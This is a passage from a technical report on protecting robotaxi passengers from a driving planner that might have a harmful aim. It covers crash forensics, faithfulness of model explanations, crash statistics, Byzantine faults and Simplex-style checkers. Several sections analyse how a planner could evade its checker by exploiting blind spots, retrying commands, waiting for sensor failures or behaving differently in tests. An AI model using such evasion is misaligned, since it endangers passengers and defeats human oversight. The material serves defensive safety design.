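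A company would narrow the gap between an office agent and a car if it built an assistant that talks to passengers, reads their messages, remembers them between trips and can direct the car. The assistant's information would include who its passengers were and that they could be hurt. It could have goals that outlast the drive, and it might be able to distinguish a test from an ordinary trip. The company couldn't rely on evidence about narrow driving networks, even if the steering software were unchanged.

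## Telling an error from a deliberate act

Suppose again that a robotaxi brakes hard on an empty motorway and a lorry hits it from behind. The investigator has four possible explanations: a part broke, the planner made a wrong decision, somebody attacked the car, or the planner had an aim that the collision served. The wreckage looks the same in every case, but the car's data would probably differ.

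| Evidence | Broken part | Wrong decision | Attack | Harmful aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and brakes | Brakes apply with no command | Brakes obey the planner | Brakes obey a command the planner never sent | Brakes obey the planner |
| Internal picture of the scene | Correct | Often wrong, e.g. a stationary car that isn't there | Correct, unless the attacker forged sensor data | Correct, including the lorry |
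| Options the planner scored | Driving on scored best | Braking scored best, with a low estimate of its risk | Driving on scored best | Braking scored best, with a high estimate of its risk |
| Replay without the lorry | Software drives on | Software still brakes | Software drives on | Software drives on |
| Other cars | Unaffected, unless they share a bad batch | Same software brakes at the same spot | Cars the attacker can reach | Same software acts wherever it could cause harm |

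The attack column lists the evidence that an intruder would leave by forging a braking command. An intruder who tampered with the planner itself would leave evidence more like that in the columns for a wrong decision or a harmful aim.

### What the recording holds

If a modular driving system stores the messages its parts send each other, an investigator can work back from the brakes to the first wrong message. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) describes how the US National Transportation Safety Board did this after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

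The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software detected her 5.2 seconds before the impact but classified her as a stationary vehicle. With 1.5 seconds left, she was in the car's lane, and the software classified her as an unknown stationary object. The planner chose a path around her position, but she kept walking. The system registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Each time the software reclassified her, it erased the record of her earlier positions, so it could not predict where she was going.

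These messages rule out a failure to detect her, because the sensors had picked her up, and a failure of the controls, because the car followed its planned path. They are also strong evidence against a harmful aim. The planner had chosen a path that would have missed a stationary object, and that path failed to avoid her because she was moving.

An error is harder to tell from a deliberate act when the car perceived its surroundings correctly, as when Waymo's car in San Antonio detected floodwater and drove into it. The investigator then needs the options that the planner scored. Suppose the log of the hard stop contains an estimated crash risk of one in a million for driving on and one in five for braking, and the planner braked. It may have chosen braking in order to crash, but it may also have ignored the risk, or another term in its cost function may have outweighed the risk.

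Other decisions in the log can help. The investigator could look for pairs of options that were equally fast and comfortable but differed in risk. A careful planner takes the safer one, and a planner that ignores risk takes either about equally often. If the planner took the more dangerous option in all of 20 such pairs, indifference would be a poor explanation, since it would produce that result only about once in a million times:

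$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

The pairs would have to come from situations like the crash, because a planner might seek collisions only when a lorry is close behind. An end-to-end network may produce a single path without scoring alternatives, in which case this evidence doesn't exist.

A log can also show that a person made the mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB findings reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). To a bystander, this would have looked like the software's earlier mistakes with school buses. The log identifies who gave the wrong answer but doesn't establish whether it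 was deliberate, since a malicious assistant could have typed the same thing.

Investigators also have to consider whether the log is complete. An intruder who can send a braking command may be able to delete the record of it, so gaps and contradictions in the log are evidence too. Independent recordings help investigators check the log. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the NTSB had video from a school's surveillance camera as well as from the car.

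### Replaying the scene with one thing changed

Wan and colleagues built a tool that finds which component of a driving system caused a simulated crash. It reruns the crash after replacing one component's output with an ideal version, which the simulator can supply because it records the true position of every object. If ideal perception prevents the crash, perception was the cause. The tool then searches for the particular message responsible. It found the right component every time on a set of real bugs, and the right message in more than 98% of cases overall, usually within 20 minutes. The tests used open-source driving software in simulation. To use the tool after a real crash, somebody would first have to reconstruct the scene.

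This method can separate a perception error from a planning error, but not a misguided planner from one with a harmful aim, because replacing either planner with an ideal one would prevent the hard stop. To tell the two planners apart, the investigator has to change what the braking would achieve, which applies the counterfactual test of intention to a recording. She could remove the lorry, or block the brakes and see whether the planner steers into a barrier instead. An ordinary error would not be expected to reappear as a different manoeuvre with the same result.

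If a network works directly from camera images, removing the lorry means editing the images. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* by masking an object in every frame and filling in a plausible background. They also had to remove its shadows and reflections, and discarded scenes where traces such as the glow of a tail light remained, because a model could still infer the vehicle from them and react to it.

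One replay is rarely enough to establish a harmful aim, because such aims are so much rarer than errors. In terms of odds,

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{harmful aim})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{error})}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that the investigator starts with odds of one to a million in favour of a harmful aim. She removes the lorry and the car no longer brakes. She would expect this result 90% of the time if the car had a harmful aim and 1% of the time if it had made an error. The result therefore multiplies the odds by 90, which raises them to about one to 11,000. Four such results in total, if independent, would raise them to about 66 to one in favour. An investigator who started with less suspicion would need more evidence to reach the same odds.

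The results must be independent, which is difficult to arrange. For example, radar reflections from the lorry might have created a false obstacle ahead. If so, removing the lorry would stop the braking in every replay, and four replays would provide no more evidence than one. A better variation keeps the lorry but slows it enough that it could stop in time. The reflections would be much the same, but braking would no longer cause a collision.

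Investigators can also compare the car with a model of a human driver in the same situation. In *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*, Thubron reports Waymo's statement that its car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before hitting the child in the Santa Monica crash, who had minor injuries. Waymo also said that, according to a peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Braking that hard is evidence against any aim to hit her. But if the modelled human also starts at 17 mph, the comparison doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly outside a school.

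### The same act in other cars

A driving system that makes a wrong decision tends to repeat the same action, even when the results differ. If the software mistakes an overhead sign for an obstacle, every car running it may brake there, whether or not anyone is behind, and only some will be hit. A system that aimed to injure its occupants would tend to reach the same result through different actions. It might brake in front of one lorry, fail to brake behind another and swerve into a barrier somewhere else. An engineer who sorted these crashes by manoeuvre could mistake them for three unrelated bugs.

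Attackers act where and when they have an opportunity, so an attack might affect only cars with a certain radio or start on a day when nobody had changed the software. A broken part usually affects one car, or several from the same batch.

Outsiders often can't make these comparisons. American companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but when researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety read the reports for 2021 to 2024, they found redactions in nearly all of the written accounts. Companies had blacked out some completely (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*).

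### Explanations that models generate

The log may also contain the reasons a vision-language-action model generated for its driving. *ReasonBreak* found only a weak link between such reasons and the path when the inputs were corrupted. Manalu and colleagues tested the link more directly in October 2026 by changing the reasons themselves.

Researchers had four driving models write out their reasoning about a scene. They then edited the text, for example changing "nudge right" to "nudge left", and had each model produce a new path from the same images. Because any change of wording might move the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

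NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 responded most consistently to changes in the meaning of its reasoning. But the most effective edit moved its path by an average of 0.64 metres, about 19% as far as blanking its cameras did (3.28 metres). Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, responded more when the researchers deleted the reasoning or replaced it with dots than when they reversed its meaning. Changing ORION's decision to the opposite direction had no more effect than a paraphrase.

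The researchers also compared the unedited reasoning with the path. When AutoVLA's text committed to left or right, the car went that way in 187 of 202 scenes on one set of data. For Alpamayo 1.5, this happened in only 71 of 155, which is slightly worse than tossing a coin. (The measure may be a little harsh. A car that nudges right within its lane on a left-hand bend still ends up to the left of where it started.)

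AutoVLA's explanations usually matched its driving, but changing the explanations barely changed the driving. Both probably depend on the images, so they agree without one causing the other. An investigator who saw only the 187 matches would trust the explanations too much.

In another test, the researchers removed the object that a model's explanation had given as the reason for its action. None of the new explanations implied that the object was still there, which suggests that the explanations depend on what the cameras see. But the path didn't always change with the explanation. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's explanation changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left, while its path stayed about the same.

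Developers can train models to produce reasons that match their actions more consistently. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) reports that the models with the most accurate paths were among the most likely to produce reasons that didn't fit their actions. A model trained for consistency matched the two better, but its path accuracy was about 5% lower. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking during the drive whether the planned path matches the stated reasoning, but warns that the reasoning can be a rationalisation after the fact.

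Comparing a car's explanation with its movement could catch a car that turns left while its text describes a right turn. It would not catch a planner that braked to cause a collision while its text described braking for debris, because the text and the movement agree. Developers train these models on ordinary explanations for driving, so the model would be expected to give an innocent reason whatever its aim. An innocent reason therefore multiplies the odds that the act was deliberate by about one, leaving them almost unchanged. A sentence that described an intention to injure someone would deserve immediate attention, but its absence is very weak evidence that the act was an error. These explanations are probably most useful for suggesting which object to remove in the next replay.

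### Robotaxi crash rates

Waymo publishes the most detailed record of any robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares these cars' crashes with police-reported crashes involving human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

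| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The injury figures count anyone hurt, inside or outside the car, so the last row is the best guide to the risk to occupants. Another advantage is that airbags deploy even in an empty car.

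Teoh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in an independent study of older data. They read each crash report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below the human rate (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75%). The Waymo rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was slightly higher in Austin, where there was little data.

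Their method depends on subjective judgements. About half of the crashed cars were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Neither comparison covers freeways, and Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to new cities or other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that those companies publish no comparable mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

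Critics also object that the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers, so some of the difference may reflect automatic emergency braking rather than better driving software, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that partly addresses this by comparing its cars with human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims. Infobae also reports Koopman's complaint that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures. For instance, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses, but this led to no collisions and so would not affect any of these rates.

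Crash types are better evidence of intent than crash totals. The simplest way for a car to hurt its occupants would be to drive into a wall. Over the distance Waymo's cars drove, human drivers would have had about 54 single-vehicle crashes in which an airbag deployed, and Waymo had none. The improvement was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 34 airbag crashes against 57 for human drivers. A planner that braked to get hit from behind would cause more of these crashes, but drivers who follow a robotaxi too closely also cause them, however well the robotaxi drives, and that is enough to explain most of them.

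### What crash-free miles can rule out

The most serious outcome is also the rarest, so it takes the most miles to measure. Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at an average rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving *N* miles without one is

$$e^{-\lambda N}$$

If λ is high enough for this chance to fall below 5%, a clean record would be surprising. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the rate, the rule that also applied to trips without an attack:

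$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

The research organisation RAND used this method in a 2016 report to ask how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers, who then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The answer was

$$N = \frac{3}{1.09 / 100{,}000{,}000} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, made a similar calculation for New York taxis, which had one fatal or serious-injury crash per 134 million miles. Matching them with 95% confidence would take 401 million crash-free miles.

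Waymo has now driven 271 million miles, nearly the distance in RAND's example, but there has been a death in a crash involving one of its cars. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and another car hit him and drove away, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). The federal reports that list this death cover only June 2025 to May 2026, not all of those miles. One death raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the distance needed to about 435 million miles, and each further death raises both. In August 2026, after Waymo's published figures end, a car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Neither victim was a Waymo passenger. Waymo says it has too few miles for a separate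 comparison of deaths.

Serious injuries allow a firmer conclusion. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles. The 95% upper bound for three events is about 7.8 divided by the distance, or 2.9 per 100 million miles. This bound covers every cause:

$$\lambda_{\text{deliberate}} + \lambda_{\text{other}} \le 2.9 \text{ per 100 million miles}$$

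Even if every one of those crashes had been deliberate, the rate of deliberate serious harm would still be below 2.9. Human drivers have about 21 serious crashes over the same distance. This conclusion doesn't depend on knowing the planner's aims, which makes it some of the best evidence available to a passenger.

But the conclusion holds only while conditions stay the same. Koopman and Wagner say their figure assumes that the test miles represent later driving and that faults are random and independent. Waymo's total also combines many software releases. If the current release has covered ten million miles without a death, those miles alone put the upper bound at 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate in RAND's example. Miles driven by earlier releases are evidence about the current one only to the extent that it behaves like them.

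Millions of miles of ordinary driving did not prepare Waymo's cars for two unusual events. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off the traffic lights, and groups of the cars stood motionless at junctions. On 4 July 2026, crowds, closed roads and heavy traffic trapped about a dozen Waymo cars after a fireworks display, some until their batteries ran out, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*.

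A harmful aim that takes effect only under certain conditions could be much worse. For example, a planner might cause a crash only above 60 mph with a lorry close behind. If its fleet drives 271 million miles on city streets, where this condition never arises, and has no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate is 1.1 per 100 million miles. The company then opens a freeway service that covers a million miles a week, and the condition arises once every 100,000 miles. If each crash is fatal, there will be about ten fatal crashes a week, roughly 900 times the upper bound. The bound was correct for city streets, but it was calculated without any freeway data. A tampered model with a hidden trigger creates the same problem even if the fleet stays on the same roads, because the attacker decides when the condition arises.

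Before release, engineers can learn more by testing the condition itself. If a lorry is dangerously close once in 100,000 miles, a test fleet would have to drive 300 million miles to meet 3,000 such lorries. A simulator can produce all 3,000 without that driving. If the planner causes no crash in any of them, its crash rate is probably below one per 1,000 encounters, or one per 100 million miles. Koopman and Wagner recommend the related approach of deliberately feeding a system faulty or unusual inputs, and say it commonly finds defects that extensive road testing has missed.

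Simulation tests are only as reliable as the simulation, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently during one. The tests also cover only the conditions their designers thought to include.

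## Designing for the worst case

Engineers can simulate 3,000 encounters with close lorries, but nobody can list every condition in which a planner might misbehave. A car's safety depends less on such a list if engineers make the *worst-case assumption*, that an untrusted component may produce the most harmful output it can, and design the rest of the car so that this output does little damage.

An engineer can assume that a component will behave in the worst possible way without believing that it is hostile, just as a company can require two signatures on large payments without suspecting its accountant of theft. With this assumption, the engineer doesn't have to predict how the component will fail. A car that can survive the worst command its planner could send can also survive whatever the planner sends because of a misread shadow, a faulty update or an intruder.

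### Traitors and cracked diodes

On 13 May 2008, a space shuttle was taking on fuel when one of its four main computers began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later, a second computer disagreed with all the others, and during troubleshooting the remaining two disagreed with each other. According to NASA's *Test Stories*, none of the four was faulty. A cracked diode in a unit that sent them data had weakened some of the signals, and because the computers' receivers differed slightly in sensitivity, each computer received a different set of messages from the same source.

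This was a *Byzantine fault*, in which a component gives conflicting information to different parts of a system. The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, who imagined generals camped around an enemy city. The generals can communicate only by messenger and must agree on a plan, but some of them are traitors who may send anything to anyone. (Lamport originally made the generals Albanian, until a colleague pointed out that there were Albanians who might object.)

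The diode's failure was accidental, but engineers who had designed the system to withstand a deliberately malicious component would have been prepared for it. NASA notes that four computers would have been enough to tolerate the fault if the designers had got the fault-handling software right.

The same thing has happened in a network developed for cars with electronic steering and brakes. When researchers bombarded its chips with heavy ions, some chips sent messages slightly too early or too late. Chips with faster clocks accepted an early message that chips with slower clocks rejected, so the network split into groups that no longer communicated with each other. Later versions have better protection.

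Engineers tend to underestimate such faults. In *Murphy Was an Optimist*, Driscoll complains that designers call a failure "not credible" when it can happen far more often than their requirements allow. According to a summary by RVS, a research group in Bielefeld, he and three colleagues also described Byzantine faults that nearly grounded a type of airliner with electronic flight controls.

### Why one traitor takes four units

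In the simplest version of the problem, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one he sent.

If one of three generals may be a traitor, they can't guarantee both that loyal lieutenants follow the same order and that they obey a loyal commander. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal, so Lieutenant 1 has to attack. If the commander sent them different orders, Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages, so he attacks then too. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who has received "retreat" must retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one of them attack and the other retreat.

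A fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, and then follows the majority of the three orders he has heard. If one lieutenant lies about a loyal commander's order, each loyal lieutenant still has two true copies and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three orders and make the same choice.

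To tolerate *m* traitors, the number of generals *n* must satisfy

$$n \ge 3m + 1$$

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a method let six generals tolerate two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing two of the six. One traitor among the three would control only two of the six roles, which the method tolerates, so three generals could tolerate one traitor. That is impossible, and the same argument works for any larger number of traitors, *m*.

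Tolerating more traitors takes many more messages. Four units, which can tolerate one traitor, need nine messages to agree on a single order, and seven units, which can tolerate two, need 156. Lamport and colleagues see only one way to reduce this work, which is to rule out some kinds of failure in advance, for example by assuming that a computer may fall silent but will never give a wrong answer. The no-intent assumption saves money in the same way, by ruling out deliberate harm.

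Lamport and colleagues also show that the generals can cope with any number of traitors if they sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature. How strong a signature has to be depends on the threat. A signature computed by simple multiplication is enough against "random malfunction", because a broken processor could produce the right one only by chance. If the threat is "malicious intelligence", the signature has to withstand somebody who is trying to work it out.

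Voting doesn't work well for a car's planner, however. Four copies of the same trained planner would share any harmful aim, so their votes would agree. Four planners of different designs might choose four different but sensible paths, whereas majority voting requires sound units to give the same output for the same input. Designers who don't trust a planner can instead have a simpler component check its commands.

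### How a checker works

A *checker* is a simpler, independent component that can block or replace the planner's commands. The Simplex architecture is one of the best-known designs. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with two sorting programs. One is slow but simple enough to prove correct, and the other is fast but too complicated to verify. The fast program can rearrange the items in a list but can't add, delete or change any. A quick check then tests whether the list is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and would be even if a human took its place.

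Nobody can check a lane change so completely. Sha therefore suggests a weaker test, which accepts a command if the system would still be recoverable afterwards. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies Simplex to systems that rely on deep learning. It describes three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. In a car, these would be the planner, a backup controller and the checker.

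Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second and a stationary lorry is 70 metres ahead. The backup controller can brake at 5 m/s², so the car needs 62.5 metres to stop.

1. The planner commands the car to hold its speed for the next tenth of a second.
2. The checker calculates that the car would then be 67.5 metres from the lorry.
3. The backup could still stop the car from there, so the checker accepts the command, even if it is a poor one.
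4. After two more such commands, the car is 62.5 metres away. Another would leave only 60 metres, so the checker rejects it and the backup brakes.

A real checker would need a margin for delays and slippery roads. *Certified Control* (2021) uses the term *recovery region* for the states from which the backup can always keep the system safe, and the edge of this region determines when the backup takes over. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the 747's. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the simpler one can handle.

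Koopman and Wagner describe the monitor/actuator pair, in which one component performs a function and the other shuts it down if the output fails a test. This suits functions that the car can do without for a while, but a car travelling at 110 km/h needs steering, so something else has to take over if the steering is shut down. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) describes a layered design with several monitors, which keeps the car operating even if a monitor is faulty.

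A checker can be much simpler than the planner because checking an answer usually takes less work than finding one, as MIT CSAIL explains in its account of a checker for self-driving cars. A simpler checker is useful because planners are hard to verify. *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes open-source driving software as a set of complex, interdependent tasks that rely heavily on neural networks.

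The backup controller can also be untrustworthy. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that uses checks while the system runs instead of advance proof that the backup is safe. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that such a system can always return to the last safe trajectory it calculated. A car could similarly accept a new command only if it already had a complete plan for stopping afterwards. If the checker rejected the next command, the car would carry out the stored plan.

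A checker does not help if the planner can interfere with it. Sha requires proof that faults in the untrusted software cannot corrupt the simple component, and that the simple component always runs in time. *S3A* (2012) applies Simplex to a main controller infected with malware, with the checker and backup on a separate chip. If a car's checker shared the planner's processor, the planner might delay it by using up processor time.

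A checker cannot protect passengers from a faulty planner if the planner can overrule it. Designers may still want to allow overruling because a simple checker causes unnecessary stops. For example, it might model the car as a slightly oversized box and block it from passing between a parked van and a wall, although the car would fit. Without an override, designers have to accept some of these stops or build a more precise checker, which is harder to verify.

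### What a miss rate is worth

Suppose a planner issues a dangerous command once in 100,000 hours on average, and the checker missed one dangerous command in 1,000 when engineers tested it. If the misses are independent of whatever made the commands dangerous, dangerous commands get through at a rate of

$$10^{-5} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-8} \text{ per hour}$$

For 3,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, this is about once in nine years. But if the planner chooses commands that the checker will miss, all of them could get past it. The rate could then be as high as 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about once every three days for the same fleet.

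The checker is the same in both cases. Its miss rate of one in 1,000 is an average over the commands in the test, and a planner with a harmful aim could send commands that the checker is more likely to miss. The weak signature in the generals' problem has a similar flaw, because it is hard to produce by accident but easy for somebody who has worked out the rule. The planner could also issue dangerous commands more often than before, in which case even 10⁻⁵ would be too low.

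It also matters why the checker misses things. If it has a fixed blind spot, such as low trailers, a planner that has learned about the blind spot can exploit it on the first attempt. If it misses commands at random, the planner can simply keep trying. At ten commands a second, it could make 1,000 attempts in 100 seconds, and the chance that at least one got through would be

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

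Designers can easily limit the planner's attempts to get a harmful command past the checker. If the checker rejects, say, three commands within a minute, the backup can keep control until the car has stopped. The planner then gets only three attempts, and the chance that one succeeds is about 0.3%, but this also means a harmless glitch will sometimes end a journey.

A blind spot is harder to deal with, which is the main reason to check recoverability instead of looking for suspicious commands. If the backup can recover from every state that the checker allows, no command can defeat the checker. The designers then have to worry about whether the conditions in their proof hold on the road.

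### How far to stay behind

Before such a checker can be used on a motorway, its designers have to decide what the vehicle ahead might do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology.

RSS calculates a safe following distance from a bad but limited scenario. The car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as the rule assumes it can. The car behind takes some time to respond, and may even be accelerating during that time. It then brakes, possibly quite gently, until it stops. The minimum distance that avoids a collision is

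$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the response time, *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, *b_r* is the least it will brake afterwards, and *b_f* is the most the front car will brake.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The response time is 1 second, the acceleration is 3 m/s², the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s². Then

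$$d = 30 + 1.5 + \frac{33^2}{8} - \frac{30^2}{16} = 30 + 1.5 + 136.1 - 56.3 \approx 111 \text{ m}$$

If the front car could stop instantly, the last term would be zero and the distance would rise to about 168 metres.

The acceleration term covers the worst case, in which the car's own planner speeds the car up while the backup is responding. If the designers assumed the planner would hold the car's speed during that second, the minimum distance would fall to 86 metres. The table shows how many cars could pass along one lane in an hour if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum distance.

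| Own planner during the response | Front car | Distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds its speed | Brakes at 8 m/s² | 86 m | 1,180 |
| Accelerates at 3 m/s² | Brakes at 8 m/s² | 111 m | 930 |
| Accelerates at 3 m/s² | Stops instantly | 168 m | 630 |

Distrusting the planner reduces the flow by about a fifth, and assuming that the front car can stop instantly reduces it by about another third. Better brakes recover much of the loss. If the rear car can rely on braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the required gap falls from 111 metres to 66. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect automated cars to brake better and respond faster than human drivers, so they suggest using different braking and response-time values for each.

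A longer required distance also makes a car brake when it doesn't need to. Suppose another car moves into the lane 120 metres ahead at the same speed. The car wouldn't have to brake under the 111-metre rule, but under the 168-metre rule the gap is too small, so it has to brake at 4 m/s² or more until the situation is safe. This takes about 1.3 seconds and cuts its speed from 108 km/h to about 89 km/h. On a busy motorway, other drivers would keep moving into the large gap, and the car would brake each time, often with somebody behind it.

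Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue for reasonable assumptions about other drivers. No manoeuvre can guarantee the safety of a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, because the cars around it could all steer into it. Avoiding every such situation would mean "staying in the parking lot". Drivers generally have a legal duty to take reasonable care, which includes allowing for other people's reasonable mistakes but not for everything they could physically do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the numerical values used in the assumptions.

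Cars do sometimes stop almost instantly, for instance by hitting a broken-down lorry, and the proof behind the 111 metres then fails. The rear car may still avoid a collision. It stops in 86 metres if it holds its speed for a second and then brakes at 8 m/s², and in just under 100 metres if its planner accelerates for that second before the backup brakes at the same rate. A collision requires the front car to stop abnormally fast while the rear car also brakes poorly, perhaps on a wet road.

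It is consistent to assume the worst of the planner but not of other drivers. A planner with a harmful aim can choose the worst command at the worst moment, but it usually can't make the car ahead hit a lorry. It could still stay exactly 111 metres behind other cars on wet roads and wait for such a crash. A designer who doesn't assume the worst of other drivers accepts this risk, which is probably small because the planner would have to wait for a very unusual event.

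### The hard stop that passes the check

RSS is meant to keep a car from causing accidents, which is not quite the same as protecting its occupants. Its first rule is that a driver must not hit anyone from behind. If a robotaxi brakes as hard as it can on a motorway that is clear ahead, and a lorry following too closely runs into it, the lorry driver has broken that rule. A checker built only on following distance would allow the robotaxi to brake, because braking can only increase its distance from whatever is ahead. It would therefore permit the deliberate crash that this report has used as its main example.

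To prevent this crash, the checker would need another rule, such as limiting braking to 3 m/s² when a vehicle is too close behind, unless the checker itself detects something ahead. But this rule could also limit braking when the planner has detected a child whom the checker has missed. Suppose a robotaxi needs to brake hard with a vehicle close behind once in 1,000 hours, and the checker fails to confirm the reason once in 1,000 such cases. It would then wrongly limit emergency braking once in a million hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at about one in a million hours, so this risk is not negligible, even if most of these failures would not be fatal.

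Rules about the vehicle behind also complicate the proof. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider requiring a car to speed up when another approaches quickly from behind. This could conflict with the need to brake for the car ahead, and the software would have to consider all the surrounding vehicles together to resolve such conflicts. Under the existing rules, it can handle each vehicle separately and apply the strictest limit.

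A designer could reasonably accept the smaller rule only for extreme cases, such as full braking with a lorry a few metres behind and nothing ahead on any sensor. The planner could then still cause milder collisions. Under the worst-case assumption, designers must state which harmful commands they have decided to leave possible.

### When the checker has the same sensors

A checker can protect a car only from dangers it detects. If the planner and the checker use the same camera and low sun blinds it, both may classify the road as clear. Their mistakes are then not independent, even though neither has a harmful aim.

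Take the same planner and checker as before, and suppose that 10% of the dangerous commands happen in low sun. The checker misses half of these, and one in 1,000 of the rest. The rate of dangerous commands that get through is

$$10^{-5} \times (0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.001) \approx 5 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}$$

This is about 50 times the rate the engineers would have calculated by multiplying the two averages. For the fleet of 3,000 cars, it means one dangerous command about every two months instead of every nine years.

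Giving the checker its own radar or lidar would help. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent subsystems to detect every object. If each missed a dangerous object once in 30,000 hours, and the misses were independent, both would miss the same one about once in 900 million hours. Engineers could then test each subsystem for tens of thousands of hours instead of testing the pair for a billion. But this reduction in testing depends on the misses being independent, and heavy rain can affect several kinds of sensor at once.

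The planner also must not control the checker's input. If the planner gives the checker its list of objects, it can leave out a lorry. Waymo's system, as described earlier, raises this problem because its main model also generates signals for validating trajectories. A more independent checker would receive readings directly from the sensors, even if it interpreted them more crudely.

In *Design of Safer Control for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Chen and Shin (2026) go further and distrust the sensors, the driving software and the human driver. Their system compares readings from different sources. If the readings conflict, it works out several versions of what may be happening around the car. In one version, for example, the radar is right about the distance to the car ahead, and in another, that car's own radio message is right. The system estimates the risk of each possible command in each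 version, then chooses a command, putting safety first. In more than 15,700 test cases, it prevented incorrect control decisions 98% of the time in rear-end collisions, the most common type.

That is a good result for a system with so little to rely on, but a 2% failure rate is high for a final safeguard. The rate is also an average over attacks the researchers chose. A planner or attacker that could find the 2% of attacks the safeguard misses would succeed much more often.

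A forum post, *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, suggests combining proofs about driving decisions with measured failure rates for sensors and mechanical parts. This is sensible for ordinary faults. But if the planner might cause harm deliberately, the failure rates need the same caution as the checker's miss rate, because the planner could wait for a sensor to fail before acting.

### Where stopping is dangerous

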